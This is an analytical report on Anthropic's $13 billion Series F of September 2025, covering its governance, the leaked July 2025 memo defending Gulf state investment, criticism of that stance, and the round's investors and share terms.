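# Anthropic's $13 Billion Series F of September 2025 and the Question of Gulf Money

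## Anthropic's funding and its position on Gulf money before July 2025

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude language models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. On 2 September 2025 the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in its Series F, a sale of new shares to private investors. One of the buyers was the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund.

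Gulf money here means investment by state-controlled funds of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. It was an awkward subject for Anthropic because its chief executive had publicly argued that democracies rather than authoritarian states should control powerful AI. In a memo leaked six weeks before the Series F, he defended Gulf investment to his staff.

Anthropic needs outside money because frontier models, the most capable of their day, cost so much to build. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A company pays for the chips and electricity before the model has earned anything, and pays again for the chips that answer customers' requests. It then usually starts on a successor that needs even more computing. In a January 2025 essay about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Amodei estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans would take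 millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

When it described its governance in 2023, Anthropic said it stayed in that race despite its worries about safety because effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and commercial success helps to pay for them. Daniel Colson, who ran a research group called the AI Policy Institute, said in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* of May 2024 that if the money ran short, the board might have to take a big technology company as a partner or "swallow any other kind of potential poison pill".

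### A public benefit corporation with a trust attached

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes balancing these interests as a requirement. But Brian Israel, the company's general counsel in 2024, told TIME that public benefit status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". I think both descriptions can be right, since the public has no obvious way to sue directors who neglect the purpose. This status does not itself stop a company from selling shares to a foreign state.

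The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, whose main use is to elect and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's power grows in steps, from electing one of the five directors to two and then three. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation set the last step for eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, or for May 2027 if that came sooner. Anthropic raised the money quickly enough that the date fell in November 2024.

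In mid-2025, the Trust could elect three of Anthropic's five directors but had chosen only two: Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, to a board that had grown to seven.

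The Trust had less control over fundraising than over the board. It had a right to advance notice of some major actions. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one trigger was a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of all votes. A sovereign wealth fund's minority stake would fall far short of that. Directors whom the Trust elects also owe stockholders the same fiduciary duties as other directors do.

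Stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent if enough of them agreed. Until November 2025, the certificate required approval from either 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares, or separate majorities of the founders' voting stock, the Series A shares and the other voting preferred shares. After that, it required either 85% or larger separate majorities. Amending the certificate also required approval from three quarters of the board. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the safety practices of AI companies, warned that the separate Trust Agreement was unpublished and might give stockholders other ways to put pressure on the trustees.

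An investor's influence therefore depends at least as much on the votes attached to its shares as on the amount it invests. Amazon and Google had invested billions by 2024, but Israel told TIME that neither owned voting shares. They could not elect directors, and their shares would not count towards a supermajority against the Trust.

### From the Series A to the Series E

Private companies like Anthropic raise money in lettered rounds, usually by selling new preferred stock in each one. If the company is sold or closes down, holders of preferred stock get their money back before holders of ordinary shares get anything. Preferred stock may or may not carry voting rights.

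A round also sets a post-money valuation, which is the price of one new share multiplied by the company's total number of shares, including the new ones. If investors put in $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, the $3.5 billion is the only money paid, and it buys about 5.7% of the company. The same share price values the company at $58 billion before the investment.

Investors often compare such a valuation with run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $100 million last month has a run-rate of $1.2 billion, even if it took in far less over the past twelve months.

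Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 from investors who included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $580 million in 2022, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. It raised another $450 million in May 2023. The cloud companies Google and Amazon then became its main source of cash. Data Center Dynamics reports that Google invested $300 million in 2022, $2 billion in 2023 and another $1 billion in January 2025, and that Amazon invested about $8 billion in all.

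Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in its Series E in March 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The venture capital firm Lightspeed led the round. The other investors that Anthropic (2025) named were all American, including Fidelity, General Catalyst, Jane Street and Salesforce Ventures, but Anthropic did not name every investor. It planned to spend the money on new models, computing capacity, safety research and expansion abroad.

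### Abu Dhabi buys FTX's shares

By then, a Gulf state had already acquired a stake in Anthropic indirectly, through FTX's bankruptcy. FTX had paid about $500 million for its Anthropic shares and collapsed in November 2022. The lawyers running the bankruptcy needed to turn its assets into cash for customers, and in February 2024 they asked the court for permission to sell the shares. According to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, they wanted to choose when to sell and to start after Anthropic's own fundraising. The judge gave permission that month.

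In March the news channel CNBC reported, from anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One source said Anthropic executives had cited national security. Other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, remained possible buyers. The versions of the story in The Block, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds* and The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* all rely on CNBC's report, so the story can look better attested than it is.

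The reports also differ on who excluded Saudi Arabia. A later article, The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, attributes the decision to FTX. This is probably a mistake, because the outlet's earlier article quotes CNBC's wording, which refers to Anthropic and its executives. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's founders could reject a buyer but took no part in the fundraising itself. On that account, the FTX estate was the seller, bankers found the buyers, the court had to approve the sale, and Anthropic vetoed Saudi Arabia but not Abu Dhabi. The reports give no reason for treating the two differently.

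Court documents filed on 22 March 2024 listed 24 buyers who would pay a total of $884 million for 29.5 million Anthropic shares. ATIC Third International Investment Company agreed to buy more than half of them, paying about $500 million for 16.6 million shares. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* describes ATIC as associated with Mubadala and so with the Abu Dhabi government. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, took 3.3 million shares for about $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity took nearly 1.5 million. About two months later, FTX's estate sold its remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, again at $30 each. Bitcoinist reported that the largest buyer was the venture capital fund G Squared.

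ATIC bought a little over a third of FTX's stake in Anthropic. According to court documents, that stake was 7.84% of the company, so ATIC's share would have been roughly 3% before later funding rounds diluted it.

This purchase gave Anthropic a Gulf shareholder about eighteen months before the Series F. After the round, reports often treated Gulf investment in Anthropic as new. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored", and other reports called QIA its first Gulf backer. These claims are wrong about who had owned Anthropic shares, but they are easier to defend as claims about whose money Anthropic had raised. ATIC bought existing shares, so its $500 million went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. The shares probably carried no votes either. Israel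 told TIME that holders of Series B stock, much of which FTX had first bought, had no voting rights.

### What Anthropic had opposed in public

Amodei made his best-known statement on authoritarian states in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that democracies must be in a position to "set the terms" for the arrival of powerful AI. His reasons, as The Decoder quotes them, were that authoritarian states might otherwise overpower the democracies and might use AI to abuse people within their own borders. He held to this view in June 2025, when the Trust appointed Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, as a trustee. In Anthropic's announcement, Amodei called democratic leadership in responsible AI development essential for global security.

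Anthropic was more specific about chips. In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei argued for strict export controls to keep China from getting millions of advanced AI chips. In April 2025 Anthropic backed the "diffusion rule", a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, including the three Gulf states. The company asked the government to lower the number of chips that such countries could buy without a licence, while still allowing larger purchases under agreements between governments.

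Anthropic's objection to data centres in the Middle East concerned large training clusters, which Amodei lists in his July memo among the things the company opposed. A government can seize machines on its own soil, demand access to them or threaten to switch them off, which is a risk for anyone training a model there.

These positions all concern who controls AI and the infrastructure behind it, not who may own shares in an AI company. A fund with a small, non-voting stake gets a share of any profits but no chips or data centre. Amodei's worry about authoritarian power could reasonably extend to those profits, but he had not said that it did. Anthropic's closest thing to a position on investment was its exclusion of Saudi investors in 2024, which it never announced as a policy and which left Abu Dhabi free to invest.

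### The Gulf becomes a source of AI capital

In May 2024 Amodei still thought efficiency would let Anthropic compete with richer rivals. He told TIME that resources would find their way to the innovative companies "as long as we can do more with less." Over the following year the rivals' resources grew a great deal, with a good part of the new money coming from the Gulf. In December 2024 QIA and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed AI investment company that Mubadala helped found, joined a $6 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI.

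At the White House on 21 January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on AI data centres in the United States. Its initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. The partners did not yet have all of the money, but the planned maximum was more than eight times the valuation Anthropic would reach in March.

American policy moved in the same direction. In mid-May President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates with a large group of business leaders. That same month, just before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, his administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In Abu Dhabi on 15 May, the American and UAE governments announced plans for the Emirati company G42 to build an AI campus with 5 gigawatts of power capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.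 A week later OpenAI and its partners said they would build a 1-gigawatt cluster there, called Stargate UAE, and expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026.

Anthropic had argued against both large training clusters in the region and the chip exports that a campus like OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi would need, so it could not build one there without reversing its position. Selling shares to a Gulf fund would not contradict any position it had stated publicly, and by the summer the company was considering it.

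## The leaked memo of July 2025 and the arguments over it

Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to Sunday 20 July 2025. WIRED obtained it and quoted it at length in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Anthropic was then negotiating a round of up to $5 billion at a valuation of about $150 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, published later that month. The company did not say whether it would still refuse Saudi money.

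### Amodei's case for taking the money

Put in order, his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The Middle East has $100 billion or more of capital, and Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to stay on the frontier without access to it.
2. The danger in dealing with authoritarian governments over AI lies in handing them its supply chain, meaning the chips and the data centres. A government that holds those could gain military dominance or leverage over democratic countries. Anthropic had opposed large training clusters in the Middle East for this reason, and also sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip.
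3. A "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", which comes without control or side agreements such as data centres, hands over none of that supply chain. It therefore avoids most of the danger.
4. The investment would probably still enrich "dictators", which Amodei called "a real downside". But he thought a company could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.
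5. Anthropic should therefore take the money, provided that it comes without such conditions.

The $100 billion is the size of the whole pool of Gulf money, and Anthropic was never going to get most of it. Amodei guessed that "many billions" were available without conditions. The relevant figure for the decision is how much more Anthropic could raise with Gulf funds than without them, but WIRED's extracts don't include an estimate.

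His critics also didn't need a principle as strong as the one he rejected. Anyone can indirectly own a small part of Anthropic by buying Amazon shares, and no company can prevent that. Anthropic could accept that people will benefit in this way and still decline to sell its own shares to a government it considers dangerous.

Amodei warned that an investor who might join future rounds has "soft power", because a company hoping for more money finds it harder to refuse a request. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the very largest sums unless it agreed to some of the things it had been resisting. He proposed to see how much it could get without agreeing to them, and then "hold firm if they ask".

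Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, told WIRED that the company had always believed the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil, and that it served customers in the Middle East, as elsewhere, under its usage policy. His statement defended the company's position on data centres, which Amodei had not proposed to change, but did not mention investment, the subject of the leaked memo.

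### The charge of hypocrisy

Amodei expected the criticism. Under the heading "Comms Headaches", he wrote that the media and Twitter were always looking for hypocrisy and were too stupid to understand the substance. Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* called the plan "a major reversal" and contrasted it with the refusal of Saudi money a year earlier. Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025) was gentler and described a "troubling, but potentially unavoidable" problem facing AI companies in general.

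Tangermann overstates the reversal, since Anthropic had never ruled out money from Abu Dhabi. The change was that the company now sought Gulf money itself.

A better version of the charge starts from *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei worried about repression inside authoritarian states as well as their power over democracies. His supply-chain argument deals only with their power abroad. If the chips stay in America, a Gulf fund's shares do not help its government build a rival system, but the profits can still help pay for repression at home.

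The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) pressed this point after MGX had become an investor. It cited the US State Department's finding of credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary arrests and censorship in the Emirates. An investment from MGX may be purely financial in Amodei's sense, but the fund's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also Abu Dhabi's national security and intelligence chief, as the article pointed out. He chairs G42 as well, and in 2020 Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked him and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for covert surveillance.

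Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's part-ownership made Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments look like "a cynical policy position". Anthropic declined to comment. The Intercept itself thought the stake was probably small and the influence limited.

A week after the leak became news, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) argued that the AI deals American companies had struck around Trump's Gulf tour, and the deregulation that followed, put economic and national interests ahead of human rights. In the published parts of the memo, Amodei counted the money that rulers would gain as a drawback, and he expected selling Claude in the region to improve health and help economic development. He did not discuss what the rulers might do to their own citizens with the money.

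He could have answered that the proceeds would hardly matter to them. Bloomberg put the size of QIA, which later joined the round, at $524 billion. If a fund of that size invested $1 billion in Anthropic and the stake grew tenfold, the $9 billion gain would be less than 2% of the fund, and the money would have earned something elsewhere. The harm from enriching them is therefore small, though people could still object that Anthropic chose such a partner.

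Selling Claude in the Gulf may matter more than selling shares there. Amodei called those product sales a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres in the region and enforced its usage policy. The Intercept found internet records suggesting that both MGX and G42 had given their staff access to Anthropic's tools. The records are not evidence of misuse, but they make enforcement of the policy important.

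### Seeking a ban, losing, and then joining in

Amodei responded directly to the charge of hypocrisy, saying it is "perfectly consistent" to want a rule that bars everyone from doing something and then, if the rule fails and everyone else does it, to do it reluctantly. People accept the same reasoning elsewhere, such as when a politician who supported a cap on campaign spending loses the vote on it and then matches her opponent's spending.

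The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the situation of two companies that must each decide whether to take Gulf money. Higher numbers are better, and they reflect everything a company cares about, including safety and its dislike of enriching autocrats. Anthropic's number comes first in each pair.

| | Rival refuses | Rival takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
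| **Anthropic takes the money** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies do better if both refuse the money than if both take it, so Anthropic has good reason to ask for a ban. Without a ban, the rival takes the money, and Anthropic then gets a payoff of 0 if it refuses and 1 if it takes the money too. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The same preferences lead Anthropic to support the ban and to take the money once the ban has failed, so Amodei is right that the two positions are consistent.

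The result depends on the numbers, though, and the table leaves out the chance that a ban passes later. Suppose a ban would be worth 3 to each company, and its probability is *p* if Anthropic refuses the money and *q* if it takes it. Refusing is then worth 3*p* to Anthropic on average, and taking the money is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. If Anthropic's choice has no effect on the ban, *p* and *q* are equal and taking the money is better unless the ban is certain. If taking the money would rule out a ban, refusing is better whenever *p* is above one third. If taking it would only halve the chance of a ban, refusing is better whenever *p* is above one half.

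The other weak assumption is that a company that refuses alone falls badly behind, which is why its payoff is 0. If other investors would supply nearly as much money, refusing alone might be worth 2, and Anthropic should then refuse even if its rival accepts.

Some objections also don't depend on what anyone else does. If it is wrong to go into business with a repressive government, it is still wrong even if every competitor has done so and a ban has failed.

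Amodei's use of the argument is odd in another way. Anthropic had never campaigned for a ban on Gulf investment, so it had not tried to stop what it now proposed to do. And if a failed ban makes it acceptable to join in, Anthropic could also have trained its models in Abu Dhabi. Amodei opposed that because of the supply-chain argument, so his case has to depend mostly on that argument.

### Erosion of standards

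Amodei addressed whether taking Gulf money would weaken the case for restrictions in a section of the memo headed "Erosion of Standards", which mostly explained why the restrictions had already failed. He wrote that without a central authority to block big data centres in the Middle East, companies would race to the bottom, each gaining an advantage by getting more deeply involved than the last. Anthropic had failed to prevent this, and he thought other companies now typically believed they could move their largest training runs, of 5 gigawatts, to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. That went well beyond the cluster OpenAI had announced for Abu Dhabi.

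He was right about the politics. On 15 July, five days before the memo, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that Biden's limits on chip exports had put an unwarranted burden on friendly countries such as the Emirates (Combs, 2025, *Do we have to alienate everybody?*). Because the Trump administration opposed restrictions, a ban was unlikely whatever Anthropic did, at least while that administration was in office.

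But Amodei himself believes that Anthropic's example changes what other companies do. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a set of safety rules tied to how capable its models become. In an interview with the Big Technology Podcast (2025), released ten days after he sent the memo, Amodei said that people inside other companies who wanted such a policy could then tell their bosses that Anthropic had one, and that its example "gave those people permission".

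An employee at another company who objects to a Gulf deal will also have a harder time if the boss can reply that even Anthropic takes Gulf money. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point that July, though without mentioning the Gulf, telling Big Technology that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

But Anthropic's restraint had not stopped OpenAI's Stargate project or xAI from taking Gulf money. Accepting the money was more likely to damage Anthropic's own credibility when it argued for export controls. Tokson still broadly agrees with the company's calls to restrict chip exports to China, though he has come to distrust its reasons for making them. A legislator who was undecided about the policy might be less forgiving.

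### How much Anthropic needed the money

The best evidence that Anthropic needed Gulf money comes from Big Technology's profile. Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion from Google, Amazon and venture capital firms, expected to lose about $3 billion in 2025, and was "running out of options for bigger checks". Falling behind was also riskier for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because most of its revenue came from businesses that built its models into their own products and could switch if a competitor's model became better.

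Amodei sounded more relaxed in the podcast interview. When the host, Alex Kantrowitz, brought up the far greater resources of rivals such as Meta and xAI, Amodei said that the quality of its staff could let a company with $20 billion basically compete with one that had $100 billion. He also expected Anthropic's data centres to be roughly as large as its competitors'.

The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. A company that gets more out of each dollar still gains from having more dollars, and "substantially harder" does not mean impossible. Amodei was also trying to persuade uneasy employees in the memo, while in public he had good reason to make Anthropic look strong. Still, if the interview is roughly accurate, refusing Gulf money would have hurt Anthropic without ruining it, and the 0 in the table is too low.

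A deeper problem is that if Anthropic's safety work depends on being at the frontier, almost any compromise that keeps it there can look worthwhile, since each one seems small next to losing that position. Amodei reasoned similarly about slowing down AI development, telling the Big Technology Podcast that one company's willingness to slow down would not stop the other companies or America's adversaries.

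In his defence, Amodei did not accept everything that would help Anthropic keep up. He ruled out a cheap, enormous data centre in Abu Dhabi. But he described the aim as making up some of the disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable", presumably than the competition. By that standard, if rivals give more away to Gulf governments, Anthropic can give more away too and still be less objectionable.

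A fixed limit, such as a maximum share of any round that Gulf funds could buy, would have been harder to argue around. The extracts WIRED published contain no such limit. Every compromise also weakens the case for having Anthropic at the frontier, because that case depends on the company behaving better there than its rivals would.

### Dependence on the next round

It is harder to hold firm every year than to do it once. In the podcast interview, Amodei used made-up figures to explain why AI companies lose money. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company spends $1 billion on its next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on the one after that. Each model brings in twice what it cost, yet the company loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

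He offered this as a reason not to worry about losses, but it also shows why soft power could grow. Each year, the company in his example has to raise ten times as much outside money as the year before, and fewer and fewer investors can provide the amount it needs. A state fund with hundreds of billions of dollars therefore becomes more valuable to it each year, even if the fund's shares carry no votes. Executives who expect to need the fund's money next year might tone down a public comment on chip exports to the Gulf without being asked, and nobody outside the company would know.

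Amodei's plan to hold firm works best if Anthropic has plenty of other investors. It was in a fair position to attract them, since its run-rate revenue had risen from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. A fund that supplies a small part of a round others are eager to join has little leverage if it threatens to stay away. The threat would be serious if the Gulf supplied a large part of the round or if investors elsewhere lost their enthusiasm for AI.

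Anthropic did later refuse a powerful partner when, in early 2026, it turned down the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful uses" (Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). In March, Amodei confirmed that the department had formally designated the company a supply chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). This is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept real consequences to keep to a position. But the Pentagon was a customer, and the dispute was public, which in The Intercept's view gave Anthropic a "killer marketing advantage". Anthropic would get no such advantage from turning down a Gulf fund in a private negotiation.

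## The September 2025 round: terms, investors and arithmetic

The reported valuation for the round Amodei was planning when he wrote his memo rose quickly. It was first $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). By 25 July, five days after the memo, it was $150 billion, and by 29 July it was $170 billion. The Financial Times reported that the investment firm ICONIQ Capital had sent Anthropic proposed terms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Seeks $170 Billion Valuation in Iconiq-Led Funding Round*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025) put the expected round at $3 billion to $5 billion, with about $1 billion from ICONIQ.

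These reports mentioned three sovereign wealth funds. Bloomberg named QIA and GIC, and The Decoder, again relaying the Financial Times, referred to an unnamed fund from the United Arab Emirates. GIC belongs to Singapore, so it is not a Gulf fund.

On 21 August, SiliconANGLE (2025) still reported that QIA and GIC had discussed joining the round. By then, at least one investor had bought Series F shares. Fidelity's *Consolidated Quarterly Holdings Report* (2026) for one of its funds dates the fund's purchase to 18 August, two weeks before Anthropic announced the round.

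Anthropic raised $13 billion, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Completes New Funding Round at $183 Billion Value* (2025) called a "larger-than-expected haul". Without that new money, the $183 billion valuation comes to $170 billion. If the July figure also excluded new money, the price had not risen since then, and investors simply bought far more stock than Anthropic had planned to sell.

### Who led and who joined

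The lead investor in a round negotiates the price and main terms with the company and normally makes one of the largest investments. Other investors then decide whether to join on those terms. Many rely partly on the lead's research, so a respected lead makes a round easier to fill.

ICONIQ began as a manager of rich families' money. Its clients include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Twitter founder Jack Dorsey. It also runs funds that invest in growing technology companies. Divesh Makan, a partner at the firm, said the investment reflected ICONIQ's "belief in [the] values" of Amodei and his team. Fidelity and Lightspeed co-led the round.

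In its announcement of 2 September, Anthropic named 21 firms, if the two arms of T. Rowe Price count as one:

| Kind of investor | Named in the Series F |
|---|---|
| Venture and growth firms | ICONIQ (lead), Lightspeed (co-lead), General Atlantic, General Catalyst, Goldman Sachs's growth equity arm, Insight Partners |
| Hedge funds and trading firms | Altimeter, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, Jane Street, XN |
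| Asset managers | Fidelity (co-lead), Baillie Gifford, BlackRock, T. Rowe Price, WCM |
| Private equity firms | Blackstone, TPG |
| Pension funds | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan |
| Sovereign wealth funds | GIC (Singapore), QIA (Qatar) |

Some of these labels are approximate. Blackstone and TPG also run growth funds, and several of the hedge funds regularly invest in private companies.

QIA is the only Gulf investor on the list. Amodei had told his staff that Anthropic would also seek money from the Emirates, but no Emirati fund appears. Amazon, Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures, which reports in July and August had linked to the round, are also absent. Anthropic called the firms outside the lead group its "significant investors", so it may not have named smaller ones.

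### The business behind the valuation

Anthropic's case to investors was mostly about growth. Its run-rate revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion by August, an average increase of more than 20% a month. The company had over 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts with run-rate revenue above $100,000 had grown nearly sevenfold in a year.

Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, had annualized revenue above $500 million three months after its full launch in May. That was roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total.

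The $183 billion valuation looks less extravagant when compared with revenue, which had grown faster than the valuation since March. Investors were paying about 37 times run-rate revenue, down from about 44 times in March, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion on a run-rate of $1.4 billion.

But run-rate revenue leaves out costs, and Anthropic did not disclose its losses in the announcement. Big Technology had put the expected loss for 2025 at about $3 billion. The new money would cover that more than four times over, but it was unlikely to last four years because the cost of each new model was rising so fast.

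Anthropic planned to spend the money on capacity to meet demand from businesses, on safety research and on international expansion, but it did not say how much would go to each. This matters for the argument that Anthropic has to raise large sums to do safety research at the frontier, because nobody outside the company could tell whether safety research would get $2 billion of the $13 billion or $200 million.

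### How much of the company the money bought

Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists two classes of Series F preferred stock, F-1 and F-2. Dividing the $183 billion valuation by the F-1 price of $140.97 gives about 1.3 billion Anthropic shares. The last column of the table uses that total.

| Class | Shares | Price per share | Amount | Part of the company |
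|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | 89.2 million | $140.97 | $12.58 billion | 6.9% |
| F-2 | 20.1 million | $20.93 | $0.42 billion | 1.5% |
| Both | 109.3 million | | $13.00 billion | 8.4% |

The total of 1.3 billion probably includes shares that did not exist yet, such as those set aside for employees. The same calculation for March, when the share price was $56.09, gives about 1.1 billion shares. Each share had therefore become a smaller part of the company by September, which is why the valuation nearly tripled while the share price rose only about two and a half times.

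The F-2 price is oddly low, 85% below what ICONIQ and the others were paying. The most likely explanation is that the F-2 shares came from converted notes. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares later, often at a price or discount agreed at the time of the loan. If the company's value rises a lot in the meantime, the lender gets very cheap shares.

Forge does not label the F-2 shares as converted notes, but its figures fit that explanation well:

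- Forge lists shares at $20.93 in the Series E, F, G and H, while the main price went from $56 to $589. A price that stays fixed through all of that was almost certainly agreed in advance.
- Anthropic sold shares for $11.23 in May 2023 and $30.00 that October. A price of $20.93 would make sense for a deal from around that time.
- Several other classes cost exactly 5% or 10% less than the main price in the same round, and discounts like these are common when notes convert.

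Anthropic was certainly borrowing through convertible notes. Amazon put $1.3 billion into Anthropic's notes in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to add $1.4 billion in the fourth, according to a summary of Amazon's accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). That does not show that Amazon received the F-2 shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed several financing agreements with its stock market prospectus in 2026 but blacked out some of the conversion prices. If the F-2 shares came from notes, Anthropic had received that $420 million before the round, and its new cash in September was closer to $12.6 billion than $13 billion.

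Fidelity's reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission are good evidence from outside Forge for the F-1 price. The Fidelity fund paid $2,791,158 for its Series F shares, which is within a dollar of the price of 19,800 shares at Forge's unrounded figure of $140.9676 each.

The share counts are less reliable. Forge gets its data from certificates of incorporation, according to *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)*, a page that republishes some of it. A certificate caps the number of shares of each class that a company may sell, and the company may sell fewer. Multiplying Forge's counts of F-1 and F-2 shares by their exact prices gives a total within about two dollars of $13 billion. Real sales would be unlikely to land so close to a round number, so Forge may have adjusted its counts to match the total that Anthropic announced.

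It seems to have done this for the next round. *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)* has two sets of Series G figures, dated 26 January and 12 February 2026. The first adds up to $30.9 billion. In the second, every class is about 3% smaller and the total is $30 billion, the amount Anthropic announced. Forge now divides the same $30 billion among the classes quite differently.

The division between F-1 and F-2 could therefore be wrong, and so could the assumption that the $13 billion includes the F-2 shares. Either error would have only a small effect on the estimate of how much an ordinary Series F investor could own. If Anthropic sold the whole $13 billion of stock at $140.97 a share, it sold 7.1% of the company, compared with 6.9% on Forge's figures.

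### What the shares entitled their owners to

Forge lists the repayment right attached to Series F stock as "1.0x", meaning investors get back what they paid, not a multiple of it. The stock is also non-participating, so an investor must choose between taking the money back and converting to ordinary shares.

An investor who put $500 million into the Series F would own about 0.27% of Anthropic. If a buyer paid $100 billion for the company, that stake would be worth about $270 million, so the investor would ask for the $500 million back instead. If the buyer paid $366 billion, twice the Series F valuation, the investor would receive about $1 billion by converting to common stock.

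With this protection, Anthropic could lose more than 85% of its value before Series F investors lost money in a sale, assuming it had not issued more preferred stock by then. Forge lists all of the company's preferred stock as having the same rank, and the amounts invested through the Series F total roughly $23 billion. A sale that left more than that after Anthropic's debts were paid would cover every preferred holder's investment.

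The 6% dividend comes to about $8.46 a share each year, or about $755 million for all the F-1 shares, but under standard terms the company pays it only if its board declares a dividend. Because the dividend is non-cumulative, Anthropic does not later owe investors for years in which it pays nothing. The term mainly stops a company from paying dividends to ordinary shareholders while skipping the preferred ones. Fast-growing companies rarely pay dividends, and investors in the Series F were hoping for a higher share price.

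Forge lists the same preference and dividend for earlier rounds, so Anthropic didn't need to offer unusual protection to raise the extra money. Assuming QIA bought F-1 shares, as the Fidelity fund did, these terms didn't give it a better deal than the other investors. Any special rights would have had to come from a separate agreement.

### Qatar's part

Anthropic confirmed that QIA took part and listed it among the significant investors. It did not disclose how much QIA invested, how many shares QIA received or whether they carried voting rights. It also did not mention any board seat, information rights, side agreement or national security review.

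QIA could have bought at most about 6.9% of Anthropic at the new price, even if it had taken every share sold at that price, and it shared the round with at least 20 other firms. An investment of $1 billion, the amount ICONIQ was discussing in July, would have bought 0.55%. QIA would have needed to invest $1.83 billion to own 1%.

Abu Dhabi probably had a larger stake than Qatar. ATIC, the company linked to Mubadala, had bought 16.6 million shares from FTX's estate in 2024. If it still held them all, its stake was worth about $2.3 billion at the Series F price, or 1.3% of Anthropic. QIA would have had to supply about 18% of the round to match that.

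Anthropic also raised much more than it had apparently planned to. Unless QIA put in over $8 billion, the other investors supplied more than $5 billion, the top of the range in July. This weakens Amodei's claim that Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital, at least for this round. He could fairly reply that he did not know in July how keen other investors would be, and that he was also thinking about later, larger rounds.

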